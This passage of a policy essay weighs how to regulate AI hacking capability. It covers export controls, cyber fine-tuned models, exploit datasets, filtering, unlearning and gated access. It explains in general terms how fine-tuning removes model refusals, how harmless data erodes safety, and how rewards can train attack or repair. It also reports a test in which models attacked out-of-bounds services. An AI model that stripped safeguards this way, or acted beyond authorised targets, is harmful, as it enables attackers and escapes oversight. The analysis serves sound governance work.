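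Nobody can say with much confidence how well existing controls have worked. The EU publishes figures on licences for surveillance tools, but only 14 member states supplied data for 2022 and 2023, and the figures do not show which country approved a sale to which destination.

### China's draft controls on AI hacking technology

China's draft export controls of October 2026 go further than Wassenaar in one respect, by naming AI hacking technology directly. Xie and Huang report that the draft would ban exports of technology for AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code. It would restrict technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, which companies could still export with a licence. The Ministry of Commerce says the technology facing a ban could help attackers target critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and would be dangerous in the hands of non-state groups.

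The draft's split between a ban and a restriction matches the technical difference between using a flaw and finding one. Defenders constantly need to find flaws but have less need for malware that keeps changing to avoid detection, so the ban covers a part of hacking that most of them can do without.

Other parts of the draft seem meant more to protect Chinese systems and technology. The draft would also ban exports of AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence and core government functions, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

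The draft shares some of Wassenaar's gaps. It excludes technology that is already public and would allow most open-source releases of AI technology almost automatically. A ministry spokesperson said that products made with the listed technologies are not covered, so a finished exploit might be exportable even if the system that wrote it is restricted. The draft is clearer about cloud access than the rules in many countries. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that installing a model with restricted technology abroad would count as an export, while remote use would not.

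### Published code and home-made tools

Critics can fairly say that the public-domain exemption defeats the purpose of the controls, because an attacker can combine a model that anyone can download with a published penetration-testing agent, without a licence for either. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) covered China's draft alongside the release of one such model, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

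The exemption did less harm when the controls were mainly about spyware. Just Security noted that surveillance software required a lot of time and extensive supporting systems, and that its makers had strong reasons to keep it private. With AI agents, more of the ability comes from the general model, and the scaffold can be short enough for one person to write and give away. The exemption therefore leaves a larger share of what an attacker needs uncontrolled.

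States could narrow the exemptions without abolishing them. Wassenaar members have already removed most encryption software from the mass-market exemption while keeping the public-domain exemption for published software. Doing the same for attack platforms would stop vendors from escaping control by selling to everyone. Ending the public-domain exemption would be much harder to justify, because defenders would lose access to published research and tools while attackers would keep the copies they had already downloaded.

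Tools that never cross a border are a bigger gap in export controls. A group exports nothing if it builds its own attack framework, as the attackers in *Sovereign by necessity?* did, and runs it from its own country. Export controls can keep customers from buying a polished product, but they cannot stop a capable group from making its own.

### The cost to defenders

Defenders also depend on these tools. SIPRI uses the term "dual-intent" for products such as vulnerability scanners, which organisations run on their own networks and criminals run on other people's. The overlap is even greater with AI agents, because one product may find, exploit and patch vulnerabilities.

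ACE shows that a control can distinguish among these users. A security company can send its tools to most of the world without applying for a license, a much lighter burden than researchers feared in 2015. The remaining burden falls mainly on defenders in countries where ACE is restricted and on small firms that can't afford a lawyer to tell them whether an exception applies. A state-run hospital in China could receive a US testing agent under ACE, but a state-run power company there could not, although an attack on either might endanger the public.

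Members could reduce the uncertainty by extending the 2017 exemption to tests that a system's owner has authorised in writing, and by applying it to software as well as technology. The law would then fit what penetration testers do. But dishonest buyers could forge the authorisation, and a vendor that ships an agent abroad usually cannot see which systems it attacks afterwards.

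## Restricting models fine-tuned for cyber operations

An attack tool depends on the model inside it, and attackers may want a model with more knowledge of hacking or fewer refusals. A government could require a licence to sell or release a general model that someone has fine-tuned for either purpose, without restricting the original model.

### Adding skill and removing refusals

In the simplest kind of fine-tuning, a developer collects example requests with the responses the model should give, then adjusts the model's parameters to make those responses more likely. This takes far less computation than the original training because the model can already process and generate language and code.

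Some cyber fine-tuning adds offensive skill. For instance, a model trained on many solved exploits may get better at defeating memory protections. Other fine-tuning only removes refusals, by training the model on examples of complying with requests it used to decline. This hardly changes the model's skill, but it lets users draw on skill the model already had.

Fine-tuning can make a model better at hacking or remove its refusals, and a rule aimed at one can miss the other. If a law covers only fine-tunes that hack better than their base model, a company can freely sell a version that hacks no better but never refuses. If it covers only the removal of refusals, a company can train a model heavily on exploits and leave its refusals in place, and anyone who gets around them has a more capable hacking tool.

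### OpenAI's cyber models

OpenAI released four cyber-specific models in 2026, and the mix of the two kinds of training changed from one to the next.

The series began in April with GPT-5.4-Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the model refuses legitimate security work less often and can analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI first offered it to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

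The May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in refusing less. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes it as "primarily trained to be more permissive" and not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's example was a published flaw in React, a popular web framework. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a demonstration exploit. The same model wrote one for a verified defender but wouldn't run it against a live website, while GPT-5.5-Cyber also built the live attack.

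In June OpenAI replaced the preview with a full version that scored higher than GPT-5.5 on three tests. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* reports scores of 85.6% against 81.8% on CyberGym, 69.8% against 63.1% on SEC-bench Pro, and 39.5% against 25.95% on ExploitGym. The product began as a more permissive GPT-5.5, but within weeks a version with the same name was outperforming GPT-5.5 at exploitation, so a regulator who had classified the preview would have had to classify the product again.

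GPT-5.6-Cyber, released in August, openly combined both kinds of training. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often several models complied with advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them, GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3%, and the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.5%. When OpenAI switched off the separate filters that screen requests to Sol, its figure rose only to 2.0%, so nearly all the refusals came from the model itself.

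The gains in skill were much less consistent. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym and on a test of finding zero-days and judging their severity. It did worse on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter reports. On ExploitBench, where an agent has to develop a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit, Sol did best within the standard limit of 300 turns. Sol was therefore already a very good exploit developer, even though it declined 98% of blunt requests for advanced attacks.

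GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November, built on the general model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trained it to find exploitable flaws and to stay within the targets that a researcher has authorised. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (Riley, 2026) describes a test that surrounds a difficult assignment with services that are easy to break into but out of bounds. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked the out-of-bounds services in 0.07% of runs and GPT-5.6-Cyber in 5.51%. A blanket ban on cyber fine-tuning would have stopped this fine-tune, which makes the model safer in one respect.

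OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks. Riley reports that the AI security lab Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except on long, multi-step tasks, where GPT-6 Cyber was stronger.

### Open-weight security models and models sold to criminals

Nobody controls who uses open-weight security models, such as the eight-billion-parameter reasoning model mentioned earlier and HackMentor, which was trained on 14,000 instructions and 30,000 conversations about security. Once somebody publishes a model's weights, a licence can affect later versions but not the copies already downloaded.

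Much less is known about models sold to criminals. The best known are WormGPT and FraudGPT, which *CyberLLMInstruct* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025) cites as examples of the growing misuse of generative AI in attacks. A seller may have fine-tuned a model on malware, removed the refusals from an open-weight model, or only written a malicious prompt for someone else's service, and the customer often can't tell which. A rule on fine-tuned models would not cover a product made with only a prompt, though the seller might be breaking other laws.

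### What cyber fine-tuning does to skill and safety

ElZemity and colleagues fine-tuned seven open-weight models, with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters, on 54,928 pairs of instructions and responses about security. About 35% of the pairs concern malware, 25% phishing and other manipulation of people, and 8% zero-day exploits. The source material includes NIST standards, hacking competitions, real phishing campaigns and malware code. Fine-tuning each model took less than two days on a single A100, a data-centre chip.

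All seven models then scored higher on CyberMetric, a set of security questions. The average gain on the full 10,000 questions was 14 percentage points, and Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 71.25% to 88.50%. But all seven became easier to manipulate or misuse in every category tested. Llama 3.1 8B's score for resisting prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in the model's input, fell from 0.95 to 0.15 on a scale where 1 is fully secure.

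The fall in safety is a more convincing result than the gains on CyberMetric, which tests cybersecurity knowledge rather than the ability to carry out attacks. Some of those gains may also come from models learning to answer in the expected format. Phi 3 Mini scored 4.8% before fine-tuning, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the scoring software probably couldn't read many of its answers.

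As ElZemity and colleagues acknowledge, the study also does not show that the malicious examples caused the loss of safety. Harmless data can have the same effect. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that harmful requests to two small models succeeded more often after fine-tuning on school mathematics, film-review sentiment or code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an experiment by He and colleagues in which 100 carefully chosen harmless examples raised the success rate of attacks above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random ones. Filters that look for toxic content can miss such examples entirely, because the data examined in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) and similar studies have nothing visibly wrong with them.

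The loss is avoidable, however. *DataShield* (2026) ranks training examples by how far they push a model towards compliance. Models fine-tuned on the 1,000 lowest-ranked examples were safer than the originals. A developer could probably use a similar method to add cyber skill without losing the refusals, although the models in those experiments were trained on general instructions, not exploits.

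### The case for restricting the fine-tune

A cyber fine-tune is much easier to single out than the hacking skill inside a general model, because it has a maker, a purpose, a release date and often a price. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026) lists the model of that name under its own code, at $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, and gives a 2027 date for OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview. A regulator could require tests before such a model is released, decide who may buy it and order its withdrawal, and programmers would still have the general model.

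OpenAI already makes roughly this distinction. It said in April that ordinary safeguards were enough to release its general models broadly, but that models trained for cyber work and made more permissive need more restricted deployment. A law would extend this practice to less careful developers.

The obvious objection to restricting these models is that defenders need them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI quotes Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps as saying that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to do work his team had tried on and off for weeks to do with earlier models. He is a partner praising a product, but an early campaign with GPT-6 Cyber did find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity.

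This is a good argument against a ban but a weaker one against licensing. OpenAI recommends its general models, with looser filters for verified defenders, for most defensive work. The people who need the fine-tune are mainly penetration testers and exploit researchers, and a licensing scheme can give them access. Licensing would still leave some defenders out. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) points out that large companies depend on open-source projects whose independent maintainers can't afford the same access. OpenAI gives selected maintainers a separate tool for finding and fixing flaws, which helps with the best-known projects but probably not with the thousands of small ones.

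### Four ways to define the restricted model

A law could define restricted models by their stated purpose, covering any model that its maker trains or markets for cyber operations. This rule would be easy to apply and would have covered all four OpenAI models on the day of release. It couldn't separate attack from defence, because OpenAI describes all four as tools for defenders. The law would therefore have to cover both uses and license the defenders. It would also depend on makers being honest, since one who trained a model on exploits and called it a coding assistant would escape the law until an investigator found the training records or an incriminating advertisement. Export officials have the same difficulty with software "specially designed" for intrusion.

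**Share of offensive training data.** A law could instead cover any fine-tune in which offensive examples exceed some share of the data, such as a tenth. Someone would then have to decide which examples count as offensive. The malware records in CyberLLMInstruct include both analysis useful to defenders and demonstrations of malware, with the malicious samples written as harmless pseudocode. Depending on how an inspector classifies these records, phishing and the other categories, the dataset's offensive share could be well under 35% or above it. A company could avoid the threshold even more simply by adding harmless data. If 10,000 of the 50,000 examples in a dataset are exploits, the offensive share is 20%. Adding 150,000 ordinary coding exercises lowers it to 5%, but the model still trains on every exploit. The law could also miss a dataset that trains a model to stop refusing requests,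 because such a dataset may contain no offensive examples.

**Removal of refusals.** The effect is large and easy to measure, at least for a hosted model. A jump from 1.5% to 95.0% on a fixed set of requests is hard to dispute. But harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, so a hobbyist who trained a model on mathematics could unknowingly make a restricted item. The law would need a high threshold, or proof that the maker intended the change. It would also miss a fine-tuned model that was skilled at cyber operations but kept its refusals, and a model that never had any.

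A developer may not need a separate fine-tune to vary what a model refuses. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as high risk. Training a model to refuse fewer requests from chosen customers would give them a permissive model without a new product. So a law of this kind should apply to the behaviour a customer receives, whether or not the model's parameters are different.

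**Measured gain over the base model.** The most direct approach is to measure how much the further training helps an attacker. This has some support in industry. The Frontier Model Forum, a body of large AI developers, suggests comparing new models with a reference model to see whether they have changed materially. But its members' safety thresholds use the words "significant", "meaningful" or "material" to describe help to attackers, and the members have not agreed on what those words mean.

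### How a threshold on measured gain behaves

Suppose, hypothetically, that a law restricts any fine-tune that solves at least ten percentage points more exploit tasks than its base model. A company fine-tunes a weak model and a strong one, with these invented results:

| Hypothetical model | Base model solves | Fine-tune solves | Gain | Share of base model's failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
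| Weak | 10% | 25% | 15 points | 17% |
| Strong | 70% | 78% | 8 points | 27% |

The law restricts the fine-tuned weak model but not the fine-tuned strong model, which solves three times as many tasks. Measuring the improvement as a ratio makes this worse, because fine-tuning multiplied the weak model's score by 2.5 and the strong model's by only 1.1.

Regulators could instead measure the share of failures that fine-tuning removes. A threshold of 25% would restrict the strong fine-tune and allow the release of the weak one, which is closer to what they want. But this measure is erratic near the top of the scale, where a rise from 98% to 99% removes half of the remaining failures and may be due to chance. A fixed ceiling on scores, such as 50%, would also restrict the strong fine-tune, but it would restrict the strong base model too, which would make the law a limit on general AI.

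Whichever formula the law uses, restricting the strong fine-tune denies an attacker only eight points. The other 70 come with the base model.

Refusals complicate the measurement further. Suppose the strong base model, as released, refuses four-fifths of the tasks and solves 70% of the rest, for a score of 14%. A fine-tune that removes every refusal but adds no skill would score 70%. That is a gain of 56 points over the released model, but no gain over the same model with its refusals removed. Regulators should publish both figures to distinguish what a customer gains from what the model learned. They should also measure from the last general release. Otherwise, a company could split a 16-point gain into two eight-point stages of training and call the halfway model a new base.

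Real scores show similar problems. On OpenAI's June figures, GPT-5.5-Cyber gained 13.6 points on ExploitGym, 6.7 on SEC-bench Pro and 3.8 on CyberGym, so a ten-point rule would restrict it on only one of the three tests. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, according to TrustList, and Build Fast with AI, a website that compares models, gives 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI ran both tests the same way, the gain is about six points, and the rule would have restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym but not its much stronger successor.

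The test set-up can affect scores as much as the training does. From Wang and colleagues' results, GPT-5.5's score on ExploitGym works out to 13%, half of what OpenAI reported for the same model. That gap is nearly as large as the gain from fine-tuning. Tests also become less useful as they age. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so no fine-tune could score higher, but it scored 39.0% on a version with tasks recent enough that it was unlikely to have seen them. A law would have to name an independent tester and let it replace the tasks often.

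A workable rule would probably start with a model's stated purpose, because that identifies most commercial products, and then test what each one refuses and how skilled it is at cyber operations to decide how strictly to treat it. The same tests could be applied to a fine-tuned model whose maker disguised its purpose, if an investigator or a competitor reported it. The share of cyber data in a model's fine-tuning set adds little, except as evidence of what the maker intended.

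### When the next general model is stronger

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capability in Astra, a general model still in testing. "Critical" is the top level of OpenAI's risk scale, and a model can reach it by developing working zero-day exploits for many well-defended systems without human help. On 10 August, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a fine-tuned model that it rated one level lower, to approved customers only. It launched Astra 24 days later, on 3 September, and OpenAI (2026) calls Astra its most capable broadly deployed model and its first to reach Critical.

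Outside tests suggest that cyber capability rose much more from one general model to the next than from a general model to its fine-tuned version. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 offensive challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network that the institute built without planting a way in. Astra broke into the network in every completed run, and Sol never did.

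The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports the institute's February estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI models can reliably finish was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, if fine-tuning let a model handle tasks 50% longer, general models would catch up in under three months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the estimate.

This is a serious objection to restricting added skill, but it applies less to restricting the removal of refusals. The institute tested Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled, but the public gets it with them on. As long as those safeguards hold, a member of the public can't readily use Astra's full skill for an attack, so a version without refusals would still make them more capable. The gain would grow with each generation, because each new general model has more skill for the refusals to hold back.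 A limit on removing refusals may therefore remain useful much longer than a limit on added skill, provided the model stays on its developer's servers. Anyone with a suitable chip and a few days can privately train the refusals out of an open-weight model.

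## Restricting exploit datasets and offensive training environments

Developers fine-tune models for cyber tasks using worked examples of attacks and practice tasks that score the model's actions. General models learn from the same material, usually mixed with far more ordinary code. A government could restrict this material instead of the finished model. Such a restriction would also affect developers who never release anything they call a hacking model.

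### Learning from examples and from results

An exploit corpus is a collection of exploits, malware and written accounts of attacks. Training on it adjusts a model's parameters so that the model better predicts each fragment of a document from the text before it. After enough documents, the model can name common weaknesses and reproduce the usual order of an attacker's work. But because this training favours text that looks right, it does little to distinguish working exploits from published ones that no longer work, which look much the same.

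In an offensive training environment, the model succeeds by obtaining a result, such as a random secret that only a successful attacker could read. Training then makes the choices that led to success more likely. Nobody has to supply a worked solution, so the model can discover methods that no write-up describes.

Exploitation suits this training unusually well because a machine can confirm success with a single comparison, checking the model's answer against a secret random string too long to guess. Patches are harder to check because a good patch has to stop the attack without changing anything else the program does, and tests cover only part of that.

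However, a yes-or-no reward gives the model nothing to learn from on a task it always fails. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average has about a 1.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 tries, while one that succeeds once in 20 has a 56% chance. So these environments mostly help models that general coding training has already made fairly good at the tasks.

Designers of training environments can help weaker models by giving credit for intermediate steps. ExploitBench already has suitable steps, and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, counts how many of the benchmark's tasks each model took to each milestone on the way to a working exploit. It gives the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 an overall score of 32%. A developer could turn such a test into a training environment with little extra work, because the score can serve as a reward. Restricting the environments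 would therefore also restrict the tests that outsiders use to measure models.

### Public collections and the companies that sell practice

Much of the offensive material is free. OffSec, which trains penetration testers, maintains Exploit-DB, an archive of published exploits. The security company Rapid7 maintains Metasploit and its exploit modules. ExploitGym and ExploitBench exist to measure models, but they are also mainly offensive because a model scores by completing an attack.

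Other collections mainly help defenders. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, which describes known flaws and rates their severity. University researchers built PrimeVul, which labels pieces of code as vulnerable or safe so that models can learn to tell them apart. An attacker could use either to choose a target, but neither shows how to complete an attack.

A lot of material is useful for both offense and defense. OSS-Fuzz has produced thousands of real crashes, many with the input that caused the crash and the later fix. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran an AI Cyber Challenge that ended in 2025 and gave teams points for triggering flaws as well as for patching them. The CyberLLMInstruct dataset mixes security standards with malware. Hacking competitions, where players break into practice systems to retrieve a secret, train both penetration testers and would-be criminals.

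Hack The Box rents vulnerable machines to people for hacking practice, and start-ups such as Mechanize sell custom environments to AI developers, mostly for general software work. The large AI developers also build their own environments and rarely say how many involve hacking, so the public collections are probably a poor guide to what the strongest models train on.

This material is hard to sort by subject. In *Beyond Single-Value Metrics*, Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025) needed a set of attack knowledge for models to forget, and they took it from threat intelligence reports, which defenders write to warn one another about attackers' methods. GPT-4o scored each report from 0 to 5 for relevance to offensive operations. The researchers treated reports that scored 5 as attack material and those below 2 as harmless, and discarded the rest. Discarding the middle gave them a clean boundary, but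 a regulator would have to decide what to do with those reports.

### One flaw that can train a fixer or an attacker

Suppose a dataset has a record of the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview exploited. The record contains the old code, the patch that corrects the length check, and a test that checks whether an overlong request crashes the server.

To train a model to fix a vulnerability, a developer gives it the server code from before the patch, lets it edit the code, and runs a test that sends the crashing request. The developer rewards the model if the server stays up and still handles normal requests. To train a model to attack, the developer leaves the server code unchanged, asks the model to write the crashing request, and rewards a crash. For a full exploit, the developer checks for a stolen secret instead of a crash. The patch is useful for attack training too, because it shows where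 the mistake is.

Developers can use the same vulnerability record to train a model to attack software or to fix it, changing only the instructions and the reward. Banning the record would therefore hinder people who fix software as much as people who attack it. A rule about rewards would target offensive training more precisely, but a reward can be a few lines of code that a developer rewrites in an afternoon.

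If states did regulate rewards, they could sensibly draw the line between triggering a flaw and gaining control. A rule could allow rewards for crashes, which defenders often need to prove that a flaw is real before they fix it, and restrict rewards for stealing secrets or running an attacker's code. This would still hinder defenders somewhat, because writing a full exploit can expose a missing defence, as it did in FreeBSD.

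### Filtering experiments in biology and medicine

Withholding training data limits a capability only if a model can't develop that capability without the data. Three sets of experiments tested this on subjects other than hacking.

For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strict version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining set. A milder version used a small classifier in the last phase of training to restore harmless documents. Filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training.

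The filtered models did no better than chance on threat-related questions given without answer options, and filtering didn't reduce their general knowledge. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology, which took roughly 17 hours on two data-centre chips. The filtering withstood 10,000 steps of this training, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred.

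The filtered models could still answer questions about information they had never learned if they were given a passage that contained the answer. Circuit breaking, a later training step that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics, made them fail this open-book test too. But no defence worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the passage.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They compared models trained on the filtered data with models trained on the same number of unfiltered examples. Filtering lowered accuracy on weapons-related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. It therefore removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, though the unfiltered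 model knew little to begin with.

Scores on code did not fall significantly. This is weak evidence about cyber filtering, because the test measured how well the model predicted code, not whether it could write working programs, and the filter didn't target code. The more useful finding for regulators is that the classifier that did best on artificial test documents did badly in practice. Adding it as a second filtering step slightly raised the model's weapons score compared with no filtering. A filter's accuracy on sample documents is therefore a poor substitute for testing the model trained on the filtered data.

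In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They tried to suppress medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the researchers either hid them from the model or left them in the text but didn't train the model to predict them.

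At the largest size, a model trained on unfiltered data needed less than a seven-thousandth of the computing to predict medical text as well as a model trained with the tokens hidden. It needed about a thirtieth of the computing to match a model trained on filtered documents. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging because the models that worry governments are much larger.

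### Why code may be different

*Deep Ignorance* suggests that its filtering worked because precise knowledge comes from a small share of documents, unlike general tendencies such as toxicity, which filtering often fails to remove.

Hacking depends partly on precise knowledge, such as ways around a particular memory defence, the commands of an attack tool, and the details of flaws in old versions of a server. Most programmers never need this knowledge, because compilers and operating systems apply the defences automatically. The best argument for filtering it out of training data is that doing so could make a model slower and less reliable at exploitation without much effect on ordinary coding.

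The rest of exploitation is reasoning about what code does, and a model can learn that from ordinary code. Token filtering doesn't prevent this, because an exploit consists largely of ordinary instructions in an unusual order.

An AI agent attacking software also works under open-book conditions, since it usually has the program, can run it, and may be able to search the web for techniques it doesn't know. Models trained on filtered biology data did well when they had the right passage to read, and a coding agent trained on filtered data can often find the passage itself.

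Missing knowledge may also be cheaper to restore in cybersecurity than in biology. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that good data, not computing, could become the bottleneck for undoing a filter, and notes that its biology material came from a project that cost over $200,000. Exploits are free to download. A fairly capable model can also produce new ones, and those that pass an automated check can be used as further training examples.

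Finally, a filter may make the model's own code less safe, if Stamos and colleagues are right that writing secure code requires recognising insecure code. A careful filter would keep advice on secure coding and remove instructions for getting past defences, but many documents contain both.

### Moonshot's test on cyber data

The most direct evidence comes from Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that announced its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in October 2026. The fullest account is Maier (2026), *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot found that its model got steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as it scaled up post-training. It traced the improvement to security content in the general data used for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to a set of security tasks among its training environments.

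Maier concludes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose. That fits the first source better than the second, where somebody chose to include the security tasks.

Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with standard defences switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the target run arbitrary code. The filtered model solved 81.0% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5% for an unfiltered version.

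Filtering therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the filtered model could still exploit about four in five flaws. Allowing three attempts may hide part of the effect. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 54% without filtering and 43% with it, and an attacker would need between four and five attempts with the filtered model to match three with the unfiltered one. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and the filtered model may never succeed at some of them, but for most tasks an attacker seems to need just a little more computing time.

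AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) adds that the filtered model still outperformed its predecessor, Kimi K3, on the cyber test. So further training raised the score more than filtering lowered it.

The filter's effect on coding is less clear. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that scores on the company's test of long coding jobs rose from 55.95% for K3 to 61.2% for K3.1 Pro. Coding evidently improved despite the filter, but only a coding score for the unfiltered version would show how much the filter reduced performance.

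The test probably also understates what filtering could do, because K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training and so started with whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. Nobody, including Beam's developer, has published a comparable experiment that trains a strong coding model without exploit material from the start.

### Unlearning cyber knowledge

A developer can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning. Lang and colleagues tested eight methods on two small open-weight models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They wrote questions about attack techniques, which the models were supposed to forget, and about ordinary computer science, which the models were supposed to retain.

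The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse so that the attack texts become less likely. A variant adds normal training on harmless texts to protect other knowledge. Negative preference optimisation is a gentler relative of gradient ascent, and representation misdirection alters the model's internal activity on unwanted topics. With Llama-3-8B, Lang and colleagues found these scores:

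| Version of Llama-3-8B | Attack questions | Computer science | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.0% | 57.2% | 62.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 13.9% | 16.0% | 28.6% |
| Gradient ascent with harmless texts | 16.8% | 30.2% | 59.8% |
| Negative preference optimisation with harmless texts | 50.1% | 55.3% | 60.0% |
| Representation misdirection | 58.7% | 56.6% | 61.1% |

The methods that removed most of the attack knowledge also did the most damage to the model. Plain gradient ascent pushed its score below the 25% expected from guessing and its fluency score to the bottom of the scale, so the method had broken the model more than it had removed its knowledge. Adding harmless texts preserved general knowledge, but the score in computer science, the subject closest to hacking, still fell by almost half. The gentler methods preserved computer science knowledge but left most of the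 attack knowledge in place.

Across the experiments, scores on attack questions and scores on computer science had a correlation of 0.97. Some of that correlation reflects crude methods that badly damaged all of the model's abilities, and better methods may do less harm. Even so, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to remove offensive knowledge after training.

A model could also score low overall and still retain some skills. After gradient ascent with harmless texts, Llama still knew a good deal about collecting data from a compromised system. The researchers then generated extra training texts on the surviving topics and ran unlearning again. This removed more of the chosen knowledge, but general usefulness fell slightly further. All of these tests used questions and answers, so they don't show whether the models became worse at carrying out attacks.

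### Four designs for a treaty

States could ban the publication of exploit datasets. Scarcity might help if good data is the bottleneck, and violations would be easier to notice than violations of a secret rule inside a company. China already has a partial ban in its 2021 rules on vulnerabilities, which forbid publishing programs made specifically to exploit flaws for attacks on networks. But existing collections have been widely copied, and defenders use published exploits to check whether their own systems are at risk. Patches would also continue to reveal flaws. A narrower ban could allow individual write-ups and cover only large packages that combine current flaws with automatic scoring for full exploitation. Independent testers would need an exemption, or governments would lose much of their ability to measure new models.

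Export control is a weaker version of the same idea. According to Global Times, China's October draft would ban exports of the core technologies of large models trained on "national key sensitive data". This description doesn't support some reports suggesting that China may add key training data to its export list, because the ban would cover the models' technology rather than the data. The quoted phrase also seems to refer to information sensitive to the state, not to exploits in general.

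Licensing the most advanced environments would be less disruptive. A licence could cover environments that reward an agent for taking full control of up-to-date software with its defences on, or that simulate a whole company network for an agent to take over. Student exercises, old flaws and crash-and-patch tasks would not need a licence. Licensing would work best on companies that sell environments, because they have customers and contracts. It would also have to cover in-house environments, or the largest developers would escape it by building their own. As coding models improve, developers will have less need to buy environments, since a model can turn a public flaw into a scored task.

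A declaration duty would let developers train as they like but require them to tell a national authority what they did. To be useful, a declaration would need to include the number of tasks that rewarded exploitation, the amount of computing used on them, and the model's performance with and without them. Maier suggests asking other developers for the same kind of comparison that Moonshot published. This requires an extra training run, which would be expensive for a large model, so the duty might apply only to late training stages or smaller test versions. Declarations don't restrict training by themselves, and developers' honesty would depend on whether anyone could inspect the training records. But the duty would barely hinder defenders, and it would give governments the evidence they need before trying anything stricter.

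Developers could also pledge not to train on exploitation. Moonshot has made a looser commitment, saying it aims not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, it justified K3.1 Pro by saying that the model was behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. Under that principle, the permitted level of hacking skill rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model.

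A stricter pledge would forbid developers from rewarding models for gaining unauthorised access, whatever other companies do. OpenAI would have to stop making cyber models or get an exemption for products restricted to defenders. The pledge would probably slow progress in exploitation somewhat, as Moonshot's result suggests, and honest developers could adopt it without waiting for a treaty. But by Anthropic's account of how Mythos Preview acquired its skill, the company could have kept such a pledge and still produced that model.

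## Restricting who may run autonomous cyber agents

Moonshot's filtered model could still exploit most of the flaws in its test. If developers can't reliably remove the skill in training, a government could let them build such models but restrict who runs them. A company would keep the model on its own servers, offer help with hacking only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked (known as gated access), and monitor what those customers do.

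### The case for checking customers

Security professionals develop exploits and move between machines inside a network as part of their ordinary work, but the same activities are crimes in other settings. Anthropic calls such activities high-risk dual use. Because testers imitate attackers, the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authority. Filtering the training data can't make that distinction, because the developer doesn't yet know who will use the model.

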